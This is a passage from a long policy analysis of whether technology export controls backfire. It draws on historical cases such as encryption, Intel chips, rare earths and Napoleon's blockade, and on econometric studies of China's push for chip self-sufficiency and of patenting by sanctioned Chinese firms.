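In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council recommended loosening the controls gradually and letting companies readily export products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. It did not recommend abolishing the controls, because it thought they still slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It also noted that companies preferred to sell a single version of a product worldwide, so the rules weakened security inside the United States too. Some of that weakness remained in 2015, when researchers found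 that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

The controls were probably imperfect at first, since they gave the intelligence agencies a few more years of reading foreign traffic. They then became too costly. If the government had kept them, they might have backfired, because foreign customers would have moved to products from companies that Washington couldn't influence. This verdict is more of a guess than the others because the amount of foreign traffic the agencies could read with and without the controls is classified.

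### Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers

In April 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. The department said the Chinese centres involved were using supercomputers for work on nuclear explosives. Fourteen months later, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China and took first place with nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. Critics of export controls have cited TaihuLight ever since.

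The dates don't fit the story very well. Designing a new processor and building a supercomputer with it takes several years, so the Sunway team must have started well before the refusal. They had already built a smaller supercomputer with Chinese processors in 2011. China would therefore probably have had TaihuLight at about the same time even if Intel had got its licence.

Tianhe-2 itself is better evidence. Its engineers replaced the missing Intel parts with an accelerator chip of their own, and by 2018 the upgraded machine ran at nearly twice its old speed. The refusal delayed the upgrade, but it also gave Chinese chip designers a customer they would not otherwise have had.

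The refusal also failed to keep Intel chips from its targets. Lind and Mastanduno report that the military university behind Tianhe-2 got around the ban to obtain Intel's Xeon processors, and that a blacklisted nuclear weapons institute obtained Intel and Nvidia chips that were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who called the Xeon ban "completely ineffective at stopping indirect sales" to shell companies.

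If the goal was to limit China's nuclear weapons research, the refusal was close to futile. It was counterproductive only if the new accelerator led to more computing power for that research than the Intel chips would have provided, and TaihuLight does not show that it did.

### Rare earths in 2010 and French cotton under Napoleon

The cases discussed so far lack a good comparison group. Two economic studies of other trade restrictions have one, because the restrictions affected some industries or regions much more than others.

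In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied China's export quotas on rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, batteries, catalysts and many other products. China mined nearly all of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, and world prices then rose 10- to 45-fold. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

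The economists gave each manufacturing industry an exposure score based on how much of each rare earth it needed, directly or through its suppliers, and how hard that rare earth was to replace. They compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010, using patents and exports from the 50 largest economies between 2002 and 2018. They used a language model to find the relevant patents, which were those that helped manufacturers use less of a rare earth or do without it.

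Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average ended up with 7.4 percent more of these patents. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 percent over the period. The effect on exports was strongest in Europe and Japan. Chinese industries, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no significant increase in these patents or in exports.

The explanation is that rare earths are hard to replace, so when their price jumps, a design that needs less of them becomes very valuable. One Korean company patented a position sensor without rare earth magnets and cited the recent rise in rare earth prices as its reason. In the economists' model, the restrictions would have moved production to China if technology had stayed the same, but when companies can innovate, the exposed industries outside China expand relative to others.

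The WTO panel found that the quotas served industrial policy, and if China's goal was to draw those industries to itself, its policy probably backfired. Two things count against a firmer verdict. The statistics compare exposed industries with less exposed ones, so they cannot show on their own that the exposed industries exported more than they would have without the restrictions. And in the model, China still gains slightly overall because foreigners pay more for its rare earths. That gain may be one reason it has turned to mineral restrictions again.

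The study is often a better parallel for Chinese AI developers than for Chinese chipmakers. It shows companies learning to use less of a scarce input, as DeepSeek did with computing power, rather than to make it themselves. New mines outside China were slow to open. The costs are also very different. A carmaker can survive a tenfold rise in the price of a few grams of metal while it redesigns a motor, but a company that trains AI models spends a large part of its budget on chips. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, found more innovation under an actual American export control, a 2007 rule on goods with military uses in China.

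In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Réka Juhász (2018) studied whether losing access to imports can help a country make the product itself. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning before France, and French spinners struggled to compete with its cheap yarn. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, a blockade cut off most direct trade between the two countries. Smugglers still brought British goods into France, but they had to take long routes, many through southern Europe. This raised the cost of British yarn much more in northern France than in the south.

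Juhász compared French regions by how much the blockade raised their cost of trading with Britain. Regions that gained more protection expanded their mechanised spinning more. They kept this advantage long after the blockade ended, and they had higher industrial output per person until the later nineteenth century. Because she compared regions within one country, national policies and the general effects of the war are unlikely to explain the result.

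The blockade shows that the mechanism critics describe is real and can outlast the restriction that set it off, although the blockade wasn't an export control and its main purpose wasn't to protect French spinners. The mechanism worked in France partly because the French could get spinning machines. Britain banned their export, but the designs and some of the mechanics who could build the machines had already crossed the Channel. A chipmaker that can't get lithography machines is worse off than the French spinners, who had access to both the designs and the mechanics.

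### When controls backfire

The export controls differ in five ways that seem to matter: how readily the target can get the technology from other foreign suppliers, how hard the technology is to reproduce, how large the target's market is, how skilled its engineers and companies are, and how many of the main supplier countries take part.

| Case | Available elsewhere? | Hard to reproduce? | Target's market | Target's skill | Did other suppliers join? | Verdict |
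|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Rarely | Yes | Small for the West | Strong in military projects, weak elsewhere | Most, with exceptions | Imperfect, perhaps futile |
| Satellites | Soon, from Europe | Moderately | Growing | High | No | Probably backfired on the US lead |
| Encryption | Yes | No | The whole world | High | Few | Imperfect, then too costly |
| Intel chips, 2015 | Through resellers | Moderately | Small but well funded | High | Not needed | Close to futile |
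| Rare earths, 2010 | Hardly | Slow to mine, easier to save | The whole world | High | Not needed | Probably backfired on industrial aims |

Five cases can't prove which condition matters most, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. But the United States lost customers in two of the cases, satellites and encryption, and in both, foreign competitors could make the products within a few years. CoCom lasted 45 years without obviously backfiring, and the rival it targeted had trouble using even the technology it stole.

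Foreign availability favours the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, because no company outside the United States and its partners sells an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips or ASML's EUV machines. Other countries would also find it much harder to design these products without American technology than they did with satellites. The controls have been less effective for older lithography machines. Washington announced its restrictions before its partners did, and in the meantime Chinese companies stockpiled machines that SMIC has since used to make chips more advanced than the controls were meant to allow.

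The main suppliers have joined, but not as firmly as in CoCom. The United States negotiates with each government separately, and a former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". South Korean companies follow the American rules, although Seoul has passed no such controls of its own. Branstetter (2024) argues in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* that the more the controls cost allied countries and companies, the more likely they are to leak. Even CoCom's members defied Washington when complying would have cost them too much. In the early 1980s, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to deliver anyway.

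The size of China's market is the factor that most clearly raises the risk of export controls backfiring. Trade with the Soviet bloc never made up more than 10 percent of the CoCom countries' trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so giving up sales there is costly for them, and a Chinese company that replaces a foreign product can sell to a huge domestic market.

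China is also much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. It now supplies about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, two products that others invented. Levin and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that some of the organisational problems that held back Soviet innovation also exist in China. But Branstetter points out that Huawei replaced restricted components faster than almost anyone had expected.

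The remaining factor is the difficulty of the technology, and chipmaking tools are much harder to develop than chips are to design. Huawei can already design a competent AI chip, but ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to turn the idea of an EUV machine into a commercial product. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know it can be done, and Huawei has hired former employees of ASML and other toolmakers for a research centre with about 30,000 staff. The engineers will still have to find or build replacements for many of ASML's specialised suppliers.

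## Whether the controls caused China's drive for chip self-sufficiency

The argument that the chip controls backfired has five premises:

1. The controls made China's leaders and companies more determined to replace foreign chips and chipmaking tools.
2. That determination brought Chinese suppliers more money, more customers and better coordination.
3. The money, customers and coordination led to better Chinese chips and tools.
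4. China would not have had those chips and tools as soon without the controls.
5. What China gained this way outweighs what the controls kept from it.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 33 percent chance. The best test of the third premise is studies of individual firms, and the best test of the fifth is counts of computing power. China's plans, budgets and purchases are evidence about the other three.

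Castro thinks the controls helped convince Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional". He also thinks every customer who leaves an American platform helps fund its Chinese rival. In Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), John Villasenor concedes that Huawei was investing in AI chips anyway, but he expects it to invest more because a shortage of American chips gives it a bigger market. Villasenor also worries that customers in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, where Huawei already sells phones and other devices, might build whole AI systems around its products once its chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's.

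Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, write that China is "doubling down on its existing deeply subsidized development efforts". They write that until recently most state money went to chip factories, on the assumption that Western technology would stay available. Much more now goes to research, which they think could lead to chips that leapfrog today's best. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes the milder position that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, which would make them imperfect but not counterproductive.

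These critics say that the controls strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency, not that they created it, so showing that the drive began before the controls doesn't refute the critics.

### Why Chinese factories bought foreign tools

Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had government money but few customers. KrASIA's *US-China tech war*, a Nikkei Asia investigation from 2021, quotes a manager at a Chinese chipmaker asking who would "bother to use and try these local-made machines". A chip plant costs billions of dollars, and one bad machine can ruin wafers that have already gone through weeks of processing. A slightly lower price for the machine would not justify that risk. But a toolmaker needs time on real production lines to find out what is wrong with its machines. Every Chinese chipmaker would have gained from having a good local supplier, but none wanted to risk its own wafers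 while the supplier improved.

An example with invented numbers shows how a threat could change this. Suppose a factory earns 100 a year with foreign machines and 80 with Chinese ones, which spoil more wafers. If Washington cuts off foreign machines and parts, a factory that depends on them earns nothing, while one with Chinese machines still earns 80. Managers should therefore buy Chinese machines only if they think the chance of a cut-off is above 20 percent. In 2017, few would have thought it was close to that. If some event persuades all of them that the chance is 25 percent, they all switch, and the Chinese toolmakers get the practice they need. Once Chinese machines are good enough to earn the factory 95 a year, even a 10 percent chance of a cut-off is enough to keep managers from switching back.

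The factories switch to Chinese machines even though Washington never cuts anyone off. But Beijing could also have ordered them to switch. If it would have done so anyway, the controls made little difference.

Days after the ZTE ban, an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a similar explanation for the slow progress in chips. It said that the Chinese system "has not yet formed a key driving force for it", as quoted by Firstpost.

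### What the ZTE ban changed

Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that Washington's decision to cut off ZTE in April 2018 shaped China's chip strategy more than the export controls of October 2022 did. Within months, ZTE went from healthy profits to the edge of bankruptcy. It survived because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump to intervene.

Chinese officials reacted quickly. In a speech that May, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping* (2021), Xi told scientists and engineers that China could not count on buying core technologies when it needed them. In July the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on American, Japanese or European suppliers. Seven were directly related to semiconductors. In November a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told national legislators that China had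 to avoid "repeating this disaster".

Xi said the same month that foreign restrictions were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". State media cut the term "self-reliance" from their international editions, so Xi was evidently not trying to influence Washington, which makes the speech better evidence than most.

But much of this language predated the ban. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* notes that Xi frequently mentioned "core technology" in an April 2016 speech. Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance* (2018) notes that China had for decades run programmes to develop its own technology, but that the focus on them was "rapidly intensifying".

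The ban probably changed the reason for the policy less sharply than Allen thinks. In Allen's view, it turned chips from one economic goal among many into an urgent matter of national security. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, writes that the Chinese government saw dependence on foreign chips as a significant security weakness, and discusses its 2014 and 2015 plans in that context. Nikkei Asia traces the worry to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American technology companies had taken part in government surveillance. Still, the ban showed, as the earlier leaks and plans had not, that Washington could nearly destroy a large Chinese company within weeks.

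The ZTE ban also had a different purpose from the chip controls that followed. The Commerce Department was punishing ZTE for breaking a settlement, not trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking. If the ban was the main thing that alarmed Beijing, then critics can't blame the October 2022 rules for that alarm. An American official told Allen that even before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". Officials had an obvious motive to believe this, because it meant that their own rules would not make China more determined.

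Before October 2022, not all Chinese companies were fully committed to self-sufficiency. In *‘De-Americanize’* (2023), Che and Liu found that many firms had been unwilling to switch to Chinese suppliers during the earlier disputes, because foreign components were better and easy to get. After the October 2022 controls, they began to change their minds, even about parts that the controls did not cover. Guangzhou Automobile, a state-owned carmaker that bought 90 percent of its chips abroad, said it aimed to eventually buy all of the roughly 1,000 chips in each car from Chinese suppliers. The later controls therefore probably made companies more determined, even if they added little to the leaders' determination.

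### A memory maker prepares to lose its suppliers

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a company in Wuhan that makes flash memory for phones and servers, began replacing its American suppliers in 2019. According to Nikkei Asia, more than 800 people, including staff at its Chinese suppliers, worked on this full-time for two years. They traced parts down to the screws and scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, rating American parts the riskiest. In 2020, after Wuhan's lockdown ended, hundreds of engineers, many of them from little-known Chinese toolmakers, worked in three shifts a day inside the plant to replace as many foreign machines as they could.

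At the time, no significant American control applied to YMTC. In a second report, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Allen points out that the company was acting out of fear of future controls. This is a very clear case of the mechanism, because restrictions on other companies got Chinese toolmakers onto a leading production line.

However, YMTC was mostly preparing a backup in case it lost access to American equipment. In 2020 one of its vice-presidents said that it still got more than 80 percent of its equipment from the United States and Japan, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top memory chip maker can’t wean itself off US for now*. YMTC kept building production lines with American machines while it worked on alternatives to them. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that YMTC would "definitely" continue to buy from American suppliers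 if it could. The risk of a cut-off seems to have persuaded its managers to pay for a backup but not to give up better machines.

The backup did little to protect YMTC. After the October 2022 rules, three American suppliers halted shipments and services almost immediately. In August 2022, YMTC had aimed to triple its share of world production to 13 percent by 2027, but by May 2023, Che and Liu reported a forecast of only 3 percent.

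That forecast may have been too gloomy. KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* cites three people who told Nikkei Asia that YMTC had largely overcome the controls by finding ways to make memory with less advanced tools. The company is building a third plant in Wuhan. But to show that the October 2022 rules sped YMTC up, a critic would need evidence that it is further along than it would have been if it had kept its American machines and carried out its plan to triple its share.

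### The money and the customers

China invests in chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Fortune (2024) puts its first round at 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, its second at 204.1 billion yuan in 2019 and its third at 344 billion yuan in 2024. The second round came a year after the ZTE ban and the third came after the October 2022 rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that either was a response.

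Allen treats the fund's second round as part of the evidence for the ZTE ban's effect. But Firstpost reported in April 2018 that the fund had closed a new round of about $32 billion in March, before the ban. That was about 200 billion yuan at the time, almost exactly the size of the second round. The ban therefore probably had little effect on how much the fund raised, but it may have affected how the fund spent the money. Two people familiar with the plans said the fund would now spend more on designing chips at home, relative to uses such as financing overseas deals.

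The growth of the third round is also weak evidence. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and if the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. By this crude estimate, based on only two earlier rounds, the controls would account for at most the remaining 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

The Big Fund is only one source of money, and other measures look more like responses to American pressure. In July 2020, after Washington had tightened the rules on Huawei, China's cabinet issued Document No. 8, which exempted most chip companies from import duties and profits tax, some for up to ten years. The cabinet also told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. In February 2023, four months after the new American rules, the Big Fund put about $1.9 billion into YMTC. The fund had been dormant because of waste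 and corruption, and Che and Liu write that the American restrictions caused Beijing to reactivate it. Guangdong province set aside more than $70 billion for chip projects that year, some of them meant to replace Western toolmakers.

However, Beijing reportedly put on hold a plan for more than a trillion yuan of new chip subsidies that officials had discussed after October 2022.

Chinese chipmaking has continued to attract money in 2026, from more sources. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes a fund that chip companies launched in June as American controls tightened. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reported in July that the state-owned insurer China Life was setting up a $737 million fund. Both funds are far smaller than the Big Fund.

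There is better evidence that the controls brought Chinese toolmakers more customers than that they brought them more subsidies. The toolmakers had received subsidies for years, but by 2021 they had full order books. Naura, the largest, increased its profit by 73 percent in 2020. An executive told Nikkei Asia that the industry had an unwritten understanding that Chinese suppliers should provide at least 30 percent of the tools in any new or expanded plant.

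By late 2025, Chinese officials were telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment for new capacity had to be Chinese, according to *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. The rule is unpublished, but officials typically reject applications that fall short. A former Naura employee said that factories such as SMIC's preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice.

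Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines because China doesn't yet make all the tools those lines need. The requirement is therefore strictest for older kinds of chips, for which Chinese factories can still legally buy many foreign machines. Current American controls can't explain why those factories buy Chinese tools instead, but fear of future controls or Beijing's long-standing wish to replace imports might.

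The need for such a rule also suggests that fear alone wasn't enough to change companies' behaviour. The same seems true of AI chips. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies are buying more domestic chips, but under direct pressure from Beijing.

### An old goal and a slow start

China had been trying to make its own chips for at least twelve years when Washington cut off ZTE. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started "mega projects" to achieve it. The Big Fund followed in 2014 and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. China aimed to meet 40 percent of its demand for chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*.

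A technical roadmap from September 2015 also set targets for chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies were to supply half the equipment for the 90- to 32-nanometre generations by 2020, and 30 percent for the 20- to 14-nanometre generations by 2025. China was to make its own EUV lithography machines by 2030. The current requirement that half of new equipment be Chinese is similar to a target Beijing set ten years earlier.

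FDD is right that the drive is older than the controls, but China was making slow progress. In 2020, factories in China made only 15.9 percent of the chips that the country used, against the target of 40 percent. Chinese-owned companies made just 5.9 percent, and foreign companies with plants in China made the other 10 percent. China was far enough behind its target that the controls could have sped up the drive.

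People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that China's chip sales rose 20 percent in 2025, to 1.73 trillion yuan. Worldwide chip sales grew at least as fast that year, so this growth doesn't settle whether the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. The article also describes a new plan for the electronics industry up to 2030, which puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" at the top of its list for building industrial strength. An analyst quoted in the article notes that the plan mentions "solving choke points". Officials took up that language in earnest after the ZTE ban in 2018, so the alarm it caused still seems to be shaping policy.

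### Solar panels and electric cars

China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, even though the United States never restricted exports of those machines. It also built a leading electric car industry with a lot of help from an American company, Tesla, which began a major push into manufacturing in China in late 2018. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and many of the suppliers Tesla helped to improve also sell to its competitors.

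Allen uses these industries to argue that China can catch up quickly without controls provoking it. He adds that the tools for making chips and solar cells are similar in many ways, and that Naura makes both. He thinks China did better in solar mainly because the technology is much simpler. He cites a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found that China was likely to beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for tools and materials. Technical difficulty and market conditions predicted the rate of progress in each segment better than the severity of American controls did.

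This is good evidence against the claims that export controls always speed up China's progress or that China needs them to succeed. It is weaker evidence about whether they sped up its progress in chips. Washington aimed the controls at the hardest segments because China depended most on foreign suppliers there. China could therefore have progressed more slowly in those segments than in others even if the controls helped it.

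Beijing also secured customers for Chinese battery makers, which it had not done for makers of chipmaking tools. For several years from 2015, it in effect reserved electric car subsidies for vehicles with batteries from an approved list of makers, which left out the big Korean ones. That gave Chinese battery makers the protected market they needed without any foreign threat. Beijing could in principle have done the same for chipmaking tools, but it would have cost more, because a car with a slightly worse battery still sells, while a slightly worse machine can ruin a factory's output. The American threat made chipmakers more willing to bear that cost. Without that threat, Beijing would probably still have forced them to buy Chinese tools eventually, but later and more gently.

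### Chinese patents and Chinese science

If the controls caused a sudden rise in self-reliance, it might show up in Chinese patents. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, searched the 6.7 million invention patents produced in China for scientific phrases such as "layered oxide structure". They then matched the patents to earlier scientific papers that used the same phrases and recorded where the papers' authors worked. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. By 2025, the Chinese share had risen to 26 percent and the American share had fallen to 17 percent. Chinese papers also had the larger share in semiconductor patents by then.

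If the controls explain this trend, it should steepen after 2018 or 2022. Chen and Esposito didn't test whether it did, but their dates suggest the shift began earlier. China overtook the United States in 2021, before the first countrywide controls. Among phrases less than ten years old, China became the leading source in 2017, the year before the ZTE ban.

Their method also can't clearly separate self-reliance from the growth of Chinese science. If 100 earlier papers contain a phrase, each gets a hundredth of the credit, whether or not the inventor read it. The Chinese share therefore rises when Chinese scientists publish more papers, and their output grew enormously over the period. More importantly, the controls restrict chips and machines, and an engineer who finds all the science he needs in Chinese journals still can't buy an EUV machine. Other measures suggest China is less independent.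 According to VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Chinese AI patents still rely heavily on US frontier technology.

There is some evidence of a change in trend among the companies that Washington targeted. Yanbo Wang of the University of Hong Kong presented a study of Chinese firms from 2010 to 2022, which BIMSA's *Chinese Firms Are Increasingly Leveraging Science for Innovation* (2025) summarises. Chinese firms used more and more science in their inventions throughout the period, but the increase sped up among those on the Entity List. It is harder to say whether the listing caused this, because Washington may tend to list companies that are already growing fast.

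### Fear of controls and controls in force

Both the fear of future controls and controls already in force give Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese tools, but controls in force also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice. Before October 2022, American companies could generally sell parts and expert help to Chinese toolmakers, and foreign toolmakers trained Chinese factories to get the most out of their machines. Some also did contract research on advanced chipmaking for Chinese clients, according to Allen's industry sources.

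The backfire argument should therefore fit 2018 to 2022 best, when Chinese companies had good reason to fear a cut-off but most could still get foreign help. Allen's data on research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers are consistent with this. Their spending grew very fast from 2015 on, both before and after the controls, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. One explanation he offers is that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 raised demand for Chinese tools without making them harder to develop, while those of 2022 and 2023 did make them harder to develop.

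He offers another explanation, that Chinese factories stockpiled foreign machines ahead of the controls and temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. A simpler explanation is that growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger. The data also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no such figures and may have responded to the controls more than anyone. So the data count against the simple story that the controls caused a boom, but they can't show that the later controls slowed Chinese toolmakers.

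If the distinction is right, vague threats and leaky rules may be the worst choice for Washington, because they frighten Chinese buyers while leaving Chinese suppliers free to learn from foreign ones. Allen similarly says that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. That is an argument against the early restrictions, but a critic of controls could take it as a reason to loosen them, and a defender as a reason to tighten them.

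Allen doubts that any American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools. He argues that if the United States offered to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. The comparison probably fits the Chinese government, but it is less useful for predicting how chipmakers would respond to resumed sales. A navy is a single buyer that follows government orders, whereas Chinese chipmakers spent years buying foreign machines while their government urged self-sufficiency. However, many chipmakers now have Chinese suppliers that they did not have in 2018, and little reason to trust that the next American administration would keep allowing sales.

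## Whether firms cut off from American technology innovate more

Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Critics of the controls can cite the 59 percent increase from 2018 to 2022, while defenders can reply that annual growth slowed from about 19 percent before 2018 to about 12 percent afterwards. Neither figure measures the listing's effect, because nobody knows what Huawei would have spent without it.

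Economists have tried to estimate that missing figure by following large numbers of Chinese firms, only some of which lost access to American technology. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the firms lost and which firms the economists compared them with.

### Comparing changes in similar firms

Most of these economists use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in firms affected by a policy with the change over the same years in similar unaffected firms. Suppose some firms lose access to American goods, and their average number of patent applications then rises from 10 a year to 16. Similar firms that keep their access go from 8 to 12. The unaffected firms gained 4 without any restriction, so the affected firms would presumably have gained 4 anyway, and the restriction accounts for only 2 of their 6 extra applications.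 A before-and-after comparison of the affected firms alone would attribute all 6 to the restriction.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can't test this directly, so they usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the policy. If the affected firms were already pulling ahead, they would probably have continued to do so without the policy.

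The assumption is hardest to defend when officials choose the firms. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that the Chinese firms Washington had put on the Entity List by 2021 filed an average of 81 patents a year from 2006 to 2017, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms that patent regularly. Researchers therefore often match each listed firm with an unlisted one that has a similar record, but they can match only on what they can measure. If American officials listed a firm because they had learned that it was close to a breakthrough, its later patents would look like a response to the listing.

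### Importers hit by the 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues found a good comparison group in the products dropped from a draft rule. In July 2006 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies to get a licence to sell China goods in 77 product groups if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. After companies objected, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59.

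The controlled goods included jet engines, lathes, bearings, telephone switching equipment and lasers. The dropped goods included textile machinery, gear-cutting machines and multimeters. Officials sometimes treated similar goods differently. They controlled one category of instruments for checking semiconductor wafers but dropped a category of optical instruments for inspecting them. The economists followed about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers until 2013, comparing those that had imported any of the controlled goods before 2007 with those that had imported only dropped ones.

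Formally, the rule restricted only military sales. But American exporters had trouble working out which Chinese customers had ties to the military, and many avoided the risk by not selling. Compared with the other importers, the affected firms cut the value of the controlled goods they bought from the United States by 89.5 percent. They didn't make up the loss elsewhere, since their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent.

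Meanwhile, they innovated more. Relative to the comparison firms, their R&D spending rose 49.1 percent, their patent applications rose 41.3 percent, and the number of inventors named on those applications rose 30.4 percent. Patents related to the controlled goods rose 65.1 percent, and all other patents rose 41.6 percent. Private firms accounted for the increase, although the sample included too few state-owned firms to support strong conclusions about them.

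These percentage increases start from a low base, since only 12 percent of the firms filed a patent application in a typical year before 2007. The 41.3 percent increase is roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms. Most of the extra applications were unrelated to the controlled goods, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that the firms adapted in many ways, such as changing their products, rather than just trying to copy the parts they had lost.

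Critics of the chip controls are more interested in the Chinese companies that could supply the missing goods. The economists found that these suppliers' patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, while their other patents did not change significantly. This fits the critics' argument that a ban helps Chinese suppliers improve. But the base was again tiny, so the increase amounts to about one extra patent a year for every fourteen suppliers.

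The supplier result has a more serious weakness. The tax invoices that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so the economists had to assume that the 2014 suppliers had always been suppliers. A company that won its customers in 2010 by patenting a good replacement would count as a supplier, while one that tried and failed would not. If that happened more often with the controlled goods, for which customers needed a replacement more, it would inflate the estimate.

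The evidence that the importers patented more is stronger than the evidence that they spent more on R&D. When the economists matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier innovation, the patent increase remained but the R&D increase was no longer statistically significant. The R&D estimate also depends on how one treats the roughly two thirds of firms that reported no R&D, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The economists used a formula that can handle zeros, but its result depends partly on whether spending is measured in yuan or thousands of yuan. With another method, which weights the comparison firms so that they track the affected ones before 2007, the increase in total patents was no longer significant, though this method could use only about a third of the data.

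Chinese industrial policy might also explain some of the increase. The same 2006 science plan that started China's chip "mega projects" also gave priority to advanced machine tools and wireless communications, which are both common among the controlled goods. Firms that used such goods might have received more help from Beijing even without the American rule. But patents also rose in the closely matched comparison, which allows each industry its own trend. The rule probably made importers patent more, though the increase is small in absolute terms and hard to estimate precisely.

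### Patents at firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List targets named companies. Cao and colleagues found 182 Chinese firms on the list in a worldwide patent database and estimated the effect of listing on those that Washington added from 2013 to 2019. They matched each of these with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records.

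After listing, the firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than their matches. The drop was 14.0 percent when the economists weighted patents by later citations, a common measure of quality. Filings at the main international patent offices fell by about 16 percent. Total patents fell by about 24 percent under a second method, which better accounts for firms joining the list in different years. High-tech patents fell significantly only under this second method.

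The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Their patents fell by about 19 percent, while those of listed firms without American collaborators rose by about 56 percent. Both numbers are rough because the economists added one to every patent count to include years with none, which distorts percentages for firms that file few patents. The increase also seems to come mainly from firms filing in more years than before, since firms without American collaborators showed no significant increase in the years when they filed at least one patent.

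This split may reconcile the World Bank study with the one on the 2007 rule. An importer that lost its American lathes still had its engineers and a reason to design alternatives. A company whose engineers had invented with Americans lost some of its expertise as well as its supplies. If this explanation is right, export controls encourage firms to invent when they cut off goods but make inventing harder when they cut off collaboration. However, the subgroups are small, and firms with American co-inventors probably differed from the rest in many other ways.

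Total patents hardly fell at the most innovative listed firms, those with patent portfolios in the top tenth of their industry, but fell by about 15 percent at the other listed firms. The top firms' international patents still fell. For chips, the results for top firms may matter more than the average, because China's progress depends on a few very capable companies.

The listings also affected unlisted Chinese firms. Those that worked in the same technical fields as prominent listed firms filed about 7 percent fewer patents. But patenting rose in fields whose inventions the affected fields build on. If a tenth of the citations to a field's patents came from affected fields, firms in that field filed about 5 percent more patents. This resembles the increase among suppliers after 2007, but it is weaker evidence for the critics because high-tech patents in these fields did not rise.

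### Shrinking companies and rising research ratios

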